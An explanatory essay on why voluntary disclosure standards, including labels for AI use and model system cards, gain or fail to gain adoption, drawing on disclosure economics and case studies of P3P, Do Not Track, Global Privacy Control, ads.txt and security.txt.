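# Why voluntary standards for disclosing AI use succeed or fail

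## What a disclosure standard is and what makes people follow one

A disclosure standard is a published format or rule for stating a fact about a product, file or piece of work that outsiders cannot easily see. The ingredient list on a food packet follows one. Since generative AI came into wide use, governments, companies and volunteer groups have written many such standards for AI. Some cover whether a person used AI to make a text, picture or program, and others cover how a developer built a model or the results of its safety tests. Most are voluntary, several compete for the same purpose, and some have been adopted far more widely than others.

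People who use or build AI have to decide how much to disclose about it. A programmer is about to send an open-source project a bug fix written mostly by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code largely on its own. The project's maintainers want contributors to name such tools in a line at the end of the message describing the change. A photographer has used AI to remove a lamp post from a street scene, and his editing software can attach a record of the edit to the file. An AI company is a week from releasing a model, and its staff are arguing over how much of an awkward test result to include in the system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that such companies usually publish at release. All of them know something that the people who receive their work do not, and deciding to disclose it is harder than writing it down.

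The programmer, the photographer and the company are the disclosers here. A relying party is anyone who reads the disclosure and acts on it, such as the maintainer reviewing the fix, the picture editor buying the photograph, or the regulator or corporate customer reading the system card. A tooling vendor makes the software or device that could write, keep or display the disclosure automatically. If the coding agent adds the line itself unless the programmer turns it off, the disclosure is default-on, and she may never decide whether to disclose. Vendors further along can also remove a disclosure, as a picture site does if it strips the record from the photographer's file when he uploads it.

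### Presence, correctness and use

People who say that a standard has been "adopted" may be referring to its presence (how many disclosers publish the statement), its correctness (how many of those statements are valid and complete), or its use (whether anyone acts on them).

Suppose a standard asks 1,000 software firms to post a file describing the data behind their models. Nine hundred post one, and 300 of those fill in every field truthfully, but no customer, journalist or regulator ever changes a decision because of a file. Presence is 90 per cent, correctness among the posted files is 33 per cent, and use is zero. A press release about the standard would report the 90 per cent. The opposite also happens. If only ten firms post the file, but a large hospital chain reads all ten before it buys software, presence is 1 per cent and the standard still informs the chain's purchase.

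Ensuring that a disclosure is correct, not just present, is hard when outsiders cannot check it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. Anyone can see whether a summary exists, but someone who can only query the finished model cannot tell whether the developer obtained consent for personal data or paid its data workers what it reported. A model may also have memorised a text and never reproduce it, so even a determined tester can miss some of the training data.

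Shen and colleagues add another problem, the "specification gap", which none of the three measures detects. A summary can be present, truthful and complete by the terms of the format and still lack the information its readers need. For example, someone who wants to know whether her medical forum posts were used to train a model learns little from a statement that the dataset contains personal information.

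### Why silence should count as bad news

There is a respectable argument that voluntary disclosure needs no enforcement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and product quality and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom's version rests on the assumption that buyers take any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

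Suppose all AI developers run the same safety test, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer pays more for a model when she believes its score is higher. She knows every developer has a score, developers can show her theirs for free, and she can check any score they show her.

1. If nobody publishes, the buyer can only assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 is losing money by staying silent, so those developers publish.
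2. The buyer now knows that the silent ones score below 50, and assumes 25. Developers between 25 and 50 publish.
3. The average among the remaining developers is 12.5, and everyone above that publishes. The silent group halves again, and again.

The process continues until only the developer at the bottom is still silent, and by then readers learn as much from its silence as they would from a published zero. Economists call this unravelling. All the pressure to disclose comes from what readers infer when a developer publishes nothing, not from law or conscience.

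Some developers stay silent once these assumptions are relaxed. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, a developer that scores 20 nets 10 by publishing. If it stays silent along with everyone below it, the buyer assumes it has the group's average score, which is also 10. Unravelling therefore stops at 20, and the bottom fifth stays silent. If publishing is free but half of the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't, a developer with a bad score can pass as untested by staying silent. On these numbers, every developer that scores below about 41 does so.

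These look like two separate frictions, and economists long modelled them separately. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, fold them into one. Each discloser has a cost $c$, which it knows and readers do not, and the value $P$ that readers place on silence solves

$$P = E[x \mid x < P + c],$$

that is, the average of the hidden quality $x$ among disclosers for whom publishing is not worth the cost. Fix $c$ at 10 for everyone and the first case comes out. Let $c$ be either zero or infinite and the second does, with the infinite cost standing for a developer that has nothing to publish.

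Their paper also shows that everyone may disclose even when disclosure has costs, contrary to a common claim. If the worst outcomes are bad enough and common enough, readers think so poorly of a silent party that even those with moderate costs disclose. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that managers volunteered a good deal of bad news, which older models without random costs would rule out. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely between firms. Such variation makes a missing test result in a system card hard to interpret, since it could reflect a lawyer's caution, a test that nobody ran, or a result the company would rather not discuss.

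The argument fails earlier for statements about AI *use*, because it assumes that readers can check the good news. For many audiences the good news is that no AI took part, and a writer has no practical way to prove that. Writers with nothing to declare stay silent, as do those with something to hide. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, notes that the absence of a recorded statement in its data does not establish that a paper's authors used no AI.

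*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the remaining assumption, that readers are sceptical when information is missing, in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to show it, and a receiver acted on what she saw or did not see. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when nothing was shown. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average and tracked how much the senders withheld, which suggests that the senders were not confused about the theory.

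The excess trust appeared when receivers got no repeated feedback, and such feedback is scarce outside a laboratory. Receivers can learn if they see, round after round, what silent senders withheld. But a person who reads an unlabelled article usually never finds out how its author wrote it. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence", which is sensible advice but rather hard to carry out.

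Partial labelling may even backfire by making unlabelled items more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which warnings on some items had this effect, even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. But Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite work by Sietsema and colleagues in which labels for news did not make unlabelled misinformation more credible. Unravelling requires unlabelled items to lose credibility, which neither result shows.

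### When disclosing pays

If readers will not punish silence unprompted, the discloser is left doing ordinary accounting. A simple rule is to disclose when

$$pB + qF > c + d.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that someone acts on the disclosure, and $B$ is the benefit to the discloser if they do. The chance that someone notices a failure to disclose is $q$, and $F$ is the sanction that follows. On the other side, $c$ is the effort of disclosing, and $d$ is the disclosure penalty, meaning the trust, credit or sales lost by disclosing. Readers do judge labelled work more harshly, as the title of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) indicates.

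Suppose, with invented numbers in an arbitrary unit, that the programmer's expected benefit $pB$ from disclosing is 2, because a maintainer might review the fix more carefully and spot a mistake. If she were caught in an undeclared use, she would lose 40, perhaps because the project would stop accepting her work. Typing the line takes effort worth 1, and she expects to lose 5 in standing. She discloses if $2 + 40q > 6$, so the maintainers must catch more than one undeclared use in ten ($q > 0.10$). If they catch fewer, she is better off saying nothing.

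If the coding agent writes the line for her, $c$ falls to zero and the threshold drops to 0.075. The improvement is limited because effort was never her main reason for not disclosing. Tools help most when there is no penalty for disclosing. Someone who faces no such penalty and expects a benefit of only 0.5 will not disclose at $c = 1$ unless someone is checking, but at $c = 0$ he will disclose without any enforcement.

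Default-on settings also shift the effort from disclosing to not disclosing. If the line appears unless the programmer removes it, and removing it takes effort she values at 1, she leaves it in whenever $2 + 40q + 1 > 5$, which only requires $q$ to be above 0.05. Even this assumes that she does the calculation, and many people never open the settings menu.

For the AI company, by contrast, $c$ is modest, because companies already produce much of the relevant information for their internal operations, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The objections listed in the report, including trade secrets and the risk of revealing vulnerabilities, all belong in $d$. Better software for drafting system cards would therefore change little.

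Wu and colleagues model the same choice in more detail for creators on a video platform. Creators who label AI content always face a discount in how viewers value it. Those who hide it keep the full value if the platform's detector misses it, but if caught they face the same discount, a further loss of trust and a penalty. The paper's charts use a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time and a further 20 per cent discount for creators caught hiding. With those values, and assuming AI videos are as good as human ones, labelling beats hiding without a penalty only if viewers value a labelled video at least 77 per cent as much as an unlabelled one. A penalty worth 30 per cent of the video's full value lowers that threshold to 42 per cent.

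So far the model only elaborates on the decision rule, but it also has the platform choose the penalty, and the platform makes its money from engagement. As AI content gets better, the platform's most profitable penalty eventually falls to zero, because catching creators who conceal AI use mostly spoils videos that people enjoy. Creators as a group always earn less when the platform mandates disclosure. The model assumes for simplicity that viewers' tolerance is spread evenly and that human creators can clear themselves at no cost when the detector wrongly flags them. But in other settings too, whoever sets $F$ may have interests that differ from the reader's.

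Rules of this kind can also make wrong predictions. *AI and the research assistant* argues that a statement of AI use identifies who used the tool on a solo paper but not on a coauthored one. If all authors had the same preferences, papers that disclose AI use should have more authors on average than papers that don't. In the raw data, solo authors disclosed *more* often than teams of any size. Perhaps this is because a lone author doesn't have to agree on the wording with anyone. The disclosures come from about four effective sources, which is too few to establish the reason.

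### The first adopters' problem

When a standard is new, $p$ is close to zero, and no single discloser can raise it much. A reader gains little by looking for a label that one file in a hundred carries, and a photographer gains little by attaching a record that one reader in a hundred will open. The engineers who tried to add signatures to the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory, through a scheme called DNSSEC spent years in this position. Steve Crocker, who chaired the security committee of the body that manages the directory, asked SC Media why anyone would sign "if nobody is checking for signatures and vice versa".

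Ozment and Schechter (2006) model this difficulty in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Each user faces a fixed cost to adopt and gets a benefit that grows with the share $x$ of users who already have. People adopt one at a time, and only when the benefit exceeds the cost, so the technology spreads only if there is some order in which every newcomer gains as soon as they join. Often no such order exists. One benefit curve they use is $\ln(1 + Qx)$ with $Q = e^M - 1$, where $M$ is what each user would get if everyone adopted. If $M$ is 3 and the cost is 1, full adoption would leave everyone much better off, but nobody gains by joining until 9 per cent of users have adopted. If the cost doubles, that threshold rises to about 33 per cent. A small saving in effort can therefore matter much more to whether a standard spreads than it does to any one discloser, which partly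 restores the case for tools.

A missing signature is also hard to interpret when only some people sign, and the same is true of a missing AI label. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. The email is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be real if she has never heard of signatures. Bob doesn't know which is the case, so he must either accept unsigned mail, which defeats most of the purpose of checking, or reject it, including real mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures. A picture editor faces the same choice with an unlabelled photograph.

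In DNSSEC, each participating domain publishes a signed table of contents, so a visitor's software knows which records should be there and can treat a missing one as evidence of tampering. Ozment and Schechter suggest that domains could use the same signed records to announce that they always authenticate their messages. Similar announcements would strengthen the unravelling argument, because a picture editor who knows that a photographer attaches a record to every file has reason to question a file without one.

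A standard can also take hold first in a group small enough to adopt it without waiting for others. SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer, spread because an organisation could switch its own machines and get nearly the full benefit at once. HTTPS, the authenticated form of the web's main protocol, could not spread this way because people browse to sites run by strangers. Visa and Mastercard increased its use by requiring it of online merchants, but in 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. Browsers still defaulted to the insecure version and relied on users to notice the difference, which most could not. HTTPS became the norm only years later, through free certificates and browser warnings about unprotected pages.

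Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew the same lessons from a broader comparison of eight groups of internet technologies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards. Early success depended most on filling a real need and giving early adopters some benefit while the rest of the internet stayed the same. Technical quality mattered surprisingly little. WEP, an early scheme for securing wireless networks, used its cipher incorrectly but still spread because network owners could turn it on by themselves and had no alternative.

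Thaler and Aboba also found that standards succeed most easily when the people who must do the work are the ones who benefit. Their counterexample is multicast between networks, a way to send one stream of data to many receivers. Applications got the main benefit, but every router along the path had to support it, and the companies that ran the routers had little reason to. Disclosing AI use seems to have the same problem, because the programmer does the work and bears the penalty, while the maintainer gets the information.

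"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) counts a protocol as a failure if it lacks mainstream implementations, deployment or actual use, and recommends waiting five to ten years before judging. By that standard, it is too early to judge much of AI disclosure. Implementation is the tooling vendor's responsibility, and the other two criteria correspond roughly to presence and use. The criteria omit correctness, perhaps because a badly formed network message tends to fail on arrival. A badly formed disclosure, however, can stay on a website for years.

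### Kinds of enforcement hook

A standard that does not reward its early followers needs an enforcement hook, which is a consequence for not disclosing or for disclosing falsely. A hook strengthens the case for disclosing by $qF$, the chance of being caught times the size of the sanction, so the chance matters as much as the size. A sanction of 40 that falls on one in fifty cases of nondisclosure adds 0.8, while a sanction of 8 that falls on nine in ten adds 7.2. Five kinds of hook are in use.

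- Legal duty. In August 2008 the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to sign .gov with DNSSEC, as SC Media reported, and AB 2013 now does the equivalent for training-data summaries in California. A duty may exist even where no statute names the standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, the law of compensation for harm. That route is slow, and it usually opens only after somebody has suffered a loss.
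- Purchase condition. A buyer or business partner refuses to deal with anyone who has not disclosed. The card companies' demand for HTTPS was a condition of this type: a merchant who refused could not take the cards. It reaches only those who want the business.
- Platform gate. The operator of a site, shop or repository sets disclosure as a term of entry. Wu and colleagues describe the labels that YouTube and Meta require on AI-made or altered media, with reduced visibility or removal for creators caught without them, and note that X, Reddit and Bluesky had no mandatory regime.
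- Automated check. Software looks for the disclosure and blocks or warns when it is missing. An SSH program remembers which servers have proved their identity before and expects the same proof next time. Such a check brings $q$ close to 1 at almost no cost per case, so even a mild sanction bites.
- Public embarrassment. Journalists, researchers or rivals publish who has disclosed and who has not. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they make public, lets readers compare companies in this way, though Shen and colleagues find it unclear what effect each of its indicators should have. A company with a reputation to protect will care more than an anonymous contributor.

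Most of these hooks detect a missing statement far more easily than a false one, because a program can seldom confirm that the text in a field is true. If a check rejects any contribution without a statement, the programmer facing the 5-point penalty can falsely write that she used no AI. She then avoids both the rejection and the penalty for disclosure, and the share of the project's contributions that include a statement goes up.

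## Four earlier web standards: P3P, Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control and ads.txt

P3P is a format for writing privacy policies that software can read. In the 2000s, Microsoft's browser blocked certain cookies that arrived without a P3P statement, so thousands of website operators added one, often without regard to whether it was true. Three other web standards have a long enough record to compare with P3P. Do Not Track is a browser signal that asks sites not to track the user, Global Privacy Control is one that asks them not to sell or share the user's data, and ads.txt is a file in which a site lists the companies that may sell its advertising space.

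Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control carry a user's request rather than a fact about a product or file, so they are not strictly disclosure standards. Comparing them is still useful because the two signals are nearly identical but the law treated them differently, though that was not the only difference between the two cases.

### P3P and the cookie filter

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, released the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A site using P3P described what it did with personal data in a structured file, called the full policy. It could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes about its cookies, which are small records a site stores in a browser to recognise a visitor later. The site's server sent these codes along with the cookie. For example, TEL meant telemarketing, and IND meant that the site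 kept data indefinitely. Any site that sent a compact policy also needed a full one.

Microsoft gave operators a reason to publish compact policies. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 rejected third-party cookies, such as those from advertising networks, if they came without a compact policy or if the policy's codes indicated that the operator collected identifying information without offering a choice.

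If an advertising network collected such information and offered no choice, the browser blocked its cookie whether the network sent honest codes or none. The network could get the cookie through by pasting in one line of false codes, because the browser could not compare the codes with what happened to the data on the network's servers.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues measured the result in *Token Attempt* (2010). The Carnegie Mellon team started from 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the records of a search engine that had already found compact policies there. They added sites holding the TRUSTe commercial privacy seal, the 100 most visited sites and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their crawler collected compact policies from 33,139 addresses. The team could not check so many policies against actual practice, so they used scripts to look for defects in the codes themselves: codes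 that did not exist, missing categories and codes that contradicted each other.

The scripts found at least one defect in 11,176 policies, or 34 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the addresses had the full policy that the standard required. Because a few hosts repeated the same bad codes across many sites, the error rate falls to 24 per cent when each distinct policy is counted only once per domain. The scan does not measure how common P3P was, since most of the sample came from sites known to use it.

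Some sites did not try to write a valid policy. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was HONK. Internet Explorer's filter checked only for combinations of codes it classed as objectionable. It ignored unknown codes and did not check that the required ones were present, so 98 per cent of the defective policies passed. Of the nearly 22,000 policies without a detectable defect, only 118 declared practices that would have led the filter to block a third-party cookie.

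Many operators had simply copied their codes. Microsoft's support site recommended an incomplete three-code string as a fix for pages that the filter broke, and the crawler found it 2,756 times. A blog run by the technical publisher O'Reilly offered another string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and the crawler found that one 4,360 times. Leon and colleagues looked at 30 sites that used the O'Reilly string. They could find no readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes. The scan had counted the string as valid because it contained no formal error, so the 34 per cent figure is a minimum.

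Internet Explorer's filter let through any site that supplied a privacy statement, as long as the statement didn't admit to practices the filter blocked. Checking whether the statement was true would have meant comparing it with what the site actually did. Stricter format checks fall between the two, and would have blocked HONK but not the O'Reilly string. Leon and colleagues expected such checks to push companies to correct their codes, but allowed that harder-to-detect errors might then become more common.

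The law might have kept P3P policies truthful. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a representation consumers could rely on. That January someone proposed sending codes that satisfied the filter along with an extra code that amounted to "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that this violated the standard and that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission would treat it as deceptive. By 2010 the commission had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy. Microsoft later dropped P3P from Windows 10, and the W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

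*Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the failure to complexity. Complexity explains the typing errors and probably the missing full policies, but it explains HONK less well.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was much simpler than P3P. When a user turned it on, the browser added one line, "DNT: 1", to every request, and sites that received the line were supposed to stop tracking that user. Browser makers adopted it quickly. Mozilla was first, followed by Microsoft in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to LWN, a news site about free software.

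Sites had no comparable reason to act, because tracking earned them advertising money and no law required them to honour the signal. In the decision rule's terms, the benefit of complying and the sanction for ignoring the signal were both about zero.

A W3C working group formed in September 2011 to agree on how sites should respond to the Do Not Track signal. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default, and the final version switched it on for anyone who accepted the express settings during setup. Advertisers objected that a signal sent this way did not express a user's choice, which the draft standard required. Yahoo announced that it would ignore the signal from that browser. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server discard the browser's signal.

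The objection was self-interested but had some merit. A preference set by default may not be the user's own, even if most Internet Explorer users would have chosen this one when asked. But if a coding agent adds a line saying that it wrote a bug fix, the line is true whether or not the programmer chose to include it. Default-on settings are therefore safer for statements of fact than for requests.

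In July 2013 the group rejected a plan from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. As Perkins Coie (2013) describes it, the plan would have limited how long companies could keep the exact web addresses a user visited but let them keep recording presumed interests, such as travel. The alliance then quit, saying in a letter printed by AdExchanger that it doubted the group could ever produce a workable standard. In a poll of the members, 26 voted against the leaders' proposal for how to continue, and 17 wanted to stop altogether, according to an article on the site of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy organization. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment.

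In 2013, California passed a law requiring sites to state in their privacy policies how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by writing that it did not respond.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser sends a header called Sec-GPC with the value 1, and scripts on the page can also read the setting. Any other value counts as no signal.

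With GPC, the legal right came before the signal. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets people tell businesses to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. In April 2020 a coalition of researchers, browser makers, advocacy groups and two newspapers proposed GPC as a way to exercise that right on all websites at once. California's rules require any covered business that sells or shares data to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) reproduces these rules with planned amendments. Rijo dates the requirement to January 2021 and finds that published counts of states with a similar requirement range from eight to twelve.

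GPC was still a W3C Working Draft in June 2026, an earlier stage than Do Not Track had reached when its group closed. Formal technical approval of the standard evidently mattered less than the duty to obey it.

Penalties were rare at first but became frequent. The Record lists penalties of $1.2 million against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and $2.75 million against Disney in February 2026, both for ignoring GPC. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million in November over claims that it failed to process opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly hard, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must also test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices. The clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford more, but it must stop selling and sharing data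 with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies.

The case against Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, shows how such a regulator can test behaviour directly. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes how investigators clicked the company's "Decline All" button and found that the click itself triggered a Meta tracker that shared personal information. Some trackers also passed data to other companies, so the agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit. Polaris paid $910,986 in California. It paid another $150,000 to Minnesota, which had investigated jointly, in the first action under that state's privacy act, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026).

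Compliance is still poor. In late 2025, Aziz and Wilson (2026, *One String to Rule Them All*) crawled 7,896 popular sites from Californian internet addresses, first without opting out and then opting out in several ways, including GPC. Every method only slightly reduced how much advertising material loaded. The advertising industry has its own coded strings for passing a user's choice from a site to its advertisers, but 82.7 per cent of the advertisers in the data never received one. According to Aziz and Wilson, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 15 per cent of publishers set the newer of these strings correctly after a GPC signal.

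These figures do not directly measure violations. The act exempts smaller businesses, and a site may show an advertisement after an opt-out as long as it does not sell or share the visitor's data to do so. Google says that it reads GPC directly and responds with non-personalised advertisements. But a March 2026 audit by webXray, a privacy auditing company, found that Google ignored opt-outs 86 per cent of the time and that 55 per cent of the sites checked set advertising cookies anyway. Google, Microsoft and Meta disputed the findings, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*, and webXray markets its tool to lawyers who bring privacy suits. Aziz and Wilson's crawl is better evidence, and its results are also discouraging.

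One cause is that advertising scripts sometimes load before the software that handles consent. Researchers told the agency's board about this in August, according to Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026). On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a rulemaking that would require businesses to honour the signal before they deploy such trackers and would expressly name GPC as a valid signal.

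GPC now has its own disclosures. A site can post a small file declaring that it supports the signal, though Rijo notes that this declares awareness, not compliance. Since January 2026, California has required sites to confirm to visitors that they have processed the opt-out. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many consent banners do this so confusingly that he wonders whether it is deliberate. A site can display "Opt-Out Request Honored" as easily as it could display HONK, so regulators have good reason to keep monitoring the traffic itself.

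Microsoft and Apple began adding GPC to their browsers only shortly before California law required an opt-out setting. From 1 January 2027, the state's Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer one that "a reasonable person" can easily find and configure (quoted in Orrick, 2025). Marteklas (2026), in *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*, reported that Microsoft began adding GPC to Edge in October 2026. The following month Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found it in a test version of Apple's browser, off by default and under the Advanced tab, where a reasonable person may not easily find it. Experts who spoke to The Markup (2025) had expected browsers to offer the setting nationwide, because limiting it to Californians would be a burden. But Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported that Google would probably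 show it only where the law requires it.

Nearly every browser offered Do Not Track within two years, but sites ignored it. With GPC, sites had a duty to respond for years before the biggest browsers could send the signal without an add-on. The makers of those browsers added support just before a legal deadline, which is strong evidence that the law prompted them to act.

GPC also borrowed its meaning from a statute, while the W3C group working on Do Not Track spent years arguing over what "tracking" meant without reaching agreement. GPC also restricts sites less, since they can go on using data themselves and passing it to contractors that are barred from reusing it. The coalition behind GPC did not need the consent of the advertising industry, which had been able to stall Do Not Track by refusing to agree. And California's rules largely remove the dispute over defaults, because whoever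 supplies the signal need only make clear, in its settings or in public, that it is meant to opt the user out. Some of these advantages came from the law too, but if the law had required sites to obey Do Not Track as it stood in 2012, courts would have had to work out what obeying meant.

### ads.txt

Ads.txt spread without any law because buyers had money at stake. Advertisers buy much of their web space in automated auctions, where the seller states which site the advertisement will appear on. Fraudsters could offer space under the name of a famous newspaper and then run the advertisement on a worthless site. In 2017 the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, published ads.txt to stop this. A publisher posts a text file at a fixed address on its own site. Each line lists an advertising exchange, the seller's account number there, and whether the account belongs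 to the publisher or to a reseller. A buyer's software can then refuse offers from accounts not on the list.

Few publishers posted an ads.txt file in the first months. That autumn Google announced that, for sites with a file, its buying tool would stop purchasing from sellers the file didn't list, and adoption climbed quickly. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues tracked the standard for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019). Among the 100,000 most visited sites, they found the file on more than 60 per cent of those that sold advertising space by auction. Aziz and Wilson, who used the files to identify advertisers, found a valid one on 2,412 of 7,727 popular sites, or 31 per cent. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that use has declined, because their sample includes sites with no advertising space to sell, which have no sellers to list.

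Google's rule also avoided the first adopters' problem. A publisher that posted a file immediately shut out anyone selling counterfeits of its ad space, even if few other publishers had posted one, so it got much of the benefit of its own work. A publisher without a file lost nothing at first.

The files contain many mistakes. Some list an exchange under its corporate domain, such as google.com, when the advertisements come from doubleclick.net. Bashir and colleagues had to clean the data before they could use it, and they found major exchanges still buying unauthorised space. Publishers have a stronger incentive to correct some errors than others. A publisher that mistypes its own account number loses sales until it fixes the error, but one that leaves an old reseller on the list loses no money right away.

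Even so, ads.txt comes much closer than P3P to letting through only true claims. Internet Explorer relied on a single statement from the party that wanted its cookie accepted. An advertising buyer can check the seller's offer against the publisher's list, which a fraudulent seller cannot edit. The publisher is also the authority on who may sell its advertising, because it authorises sellers by naming them in the file. But the check covers only that authorisation, so someone who builds a worthless site, fills it with fake visitors and posts an accurate ads.txt file will pass.

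## security.txt: a contact file for reporting vulnerabilities

Like ads.txt, security.txt is a text file that a site posts at a fixed address. It lists whom to contact about a security flaw, and its readers are mostly security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems and report them so the owners can fix them. Unlike with ads.txt, no buyer withholds money from a site that lacks the file.

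Researchers who find a vulnerability often have trouble finding the right person to tell. Johnson (2026) writes in *Django* that when a site gives no contact, researchers guess at addresses, message strangers on social media, give up, or publish the flaw where attackers can also read it. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) covers services that exposed users' data through links sent by text message. For 165 of them, the researchers had to use whatever public contact they could find.

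Governments also have trouble finding the right contact. The Dutch Digital Trust Center, which warns companies about weaknesses in their systems, usually starts with only an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Its staff work out the domain name, search the site for a phone number or email address, and hope the warning reaches someone who will act on it, according to *A clear system for publishing vulnerability disclosure policies and contact info* from SIDN, which runs the .nl domain.

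### What goes in the file

A short valid file looks like this:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Contact: tel:+1-201-555-0123
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Preferred-Languages: en, fr
```

The only required fields in a security.txt file are Contact and Expires. A site can list several contacts in order of preference but only one expiry date, after which researchers should stop relying on the file. Optional fields link to the owner's policy on reporting flaws, an encryption key, a page thanking past reporters, and security job openings. The file belongs at /.well-known/security.txt and covers only the domain that serves it, so a company with a separate domain for its shop needs a second copy there.

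An intruder who takes over a site can replace the contact in its security.txt file with his own and collect the reports. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich) therefore recommends adding a digital signature and a "Canonical" field, which lists the addresses where the genuine file is located. For the same reason, it advises against using the file to report a break-in. Krebs (2021), in *Does Your Organization Have a Security.txt File?*, had hoped the file would help people report break-ins, for instance when criminals are selling access to a company's network.

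Foudil and Shafranovich posted their first draft in September 2017. After many revisions, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9116 in April 2022. The document has the IETF's consensus, but it is informational and so not on the track to becoming a formal internet standard. The Dutch government nevertheless made the file compulsory for public bodies a year after publication.

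### How many sites have one

Findlay and Abdou's *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification* scanned the million most popular domains in December 2021 and found a valid file on 4,864, or 0.49 per cent. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* found one on 9,927 of the 819,002 sites that responded, or 1.2 per cent. HTTP Archive, a project that crawls the web to track how sites are built, found the file on 1.82 per cent of desktop sites in 2025, up from 1 per cent in 2024.

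The scans differ on growth. Helme counted only about 10 per cent more files than in 2022. The monitoring company URIports found that the number nearly doubled in a much shorter time, from 6,816 in April 2024 (*Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes*) to 12,510 in 2025 (*Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption*, 2025). But Helme counts only files he classes as valid, whereas URIports counts any file, and only about 5,500 of its 12,510 met the standard. The adoption rate, between 1 and 2 per cent, is more reliable than any trend drawn by comparing scans.

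Large organisations are much more likely to have a security.txt file. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, crawled popular sites every week for most of 15 months and found the file on 11 to 16 per cent of the top 100 sites but only about 1 per cent of the top 100,000. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, reported that 10 of the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index had the file in 2023 and 35 had it in January 2025.

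Companies that make devices do worse. *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (hartwork, 2025) checked 50 companies that use the software library libexpat in their hardware and found that 39, including Intel, HP and Sony, had no security.txt file. hartwork had tried to write to such companies about a security issue in April 2024 and eventually gave up on one, Humax Digital.

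### Why the Czech Republic leads

*Security.txt*, an undated survey by the data company Dataprovider.com, found the file on about 209,000 of 38.7 million business and shopping sites, or 0.54 per cent. The share was 7 per cent in the Czech Republic and 5 per cent in Slovakia. In Germany, a government measurement found the file on 1.8 per cent of all websites, according to famesystems' *Only 1.8 Percent* (2026).

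Government mandates don't explain the numbers well. The clearest mandate is in the Netherlands. Since 25 May 2023, public bodies there have had to use the file or explain why they don't, according to *security.txt mandatory for Dutch government* (2023) by the Netherlands Standardisation Forum (Forum Standaardisatie). Nearly 20 per cent of the government sites that the forum measured already had the file. The duty to explain seems to have little force, since a 2025 review by the forum found that no ministry explained its departures from the policy on open standards.

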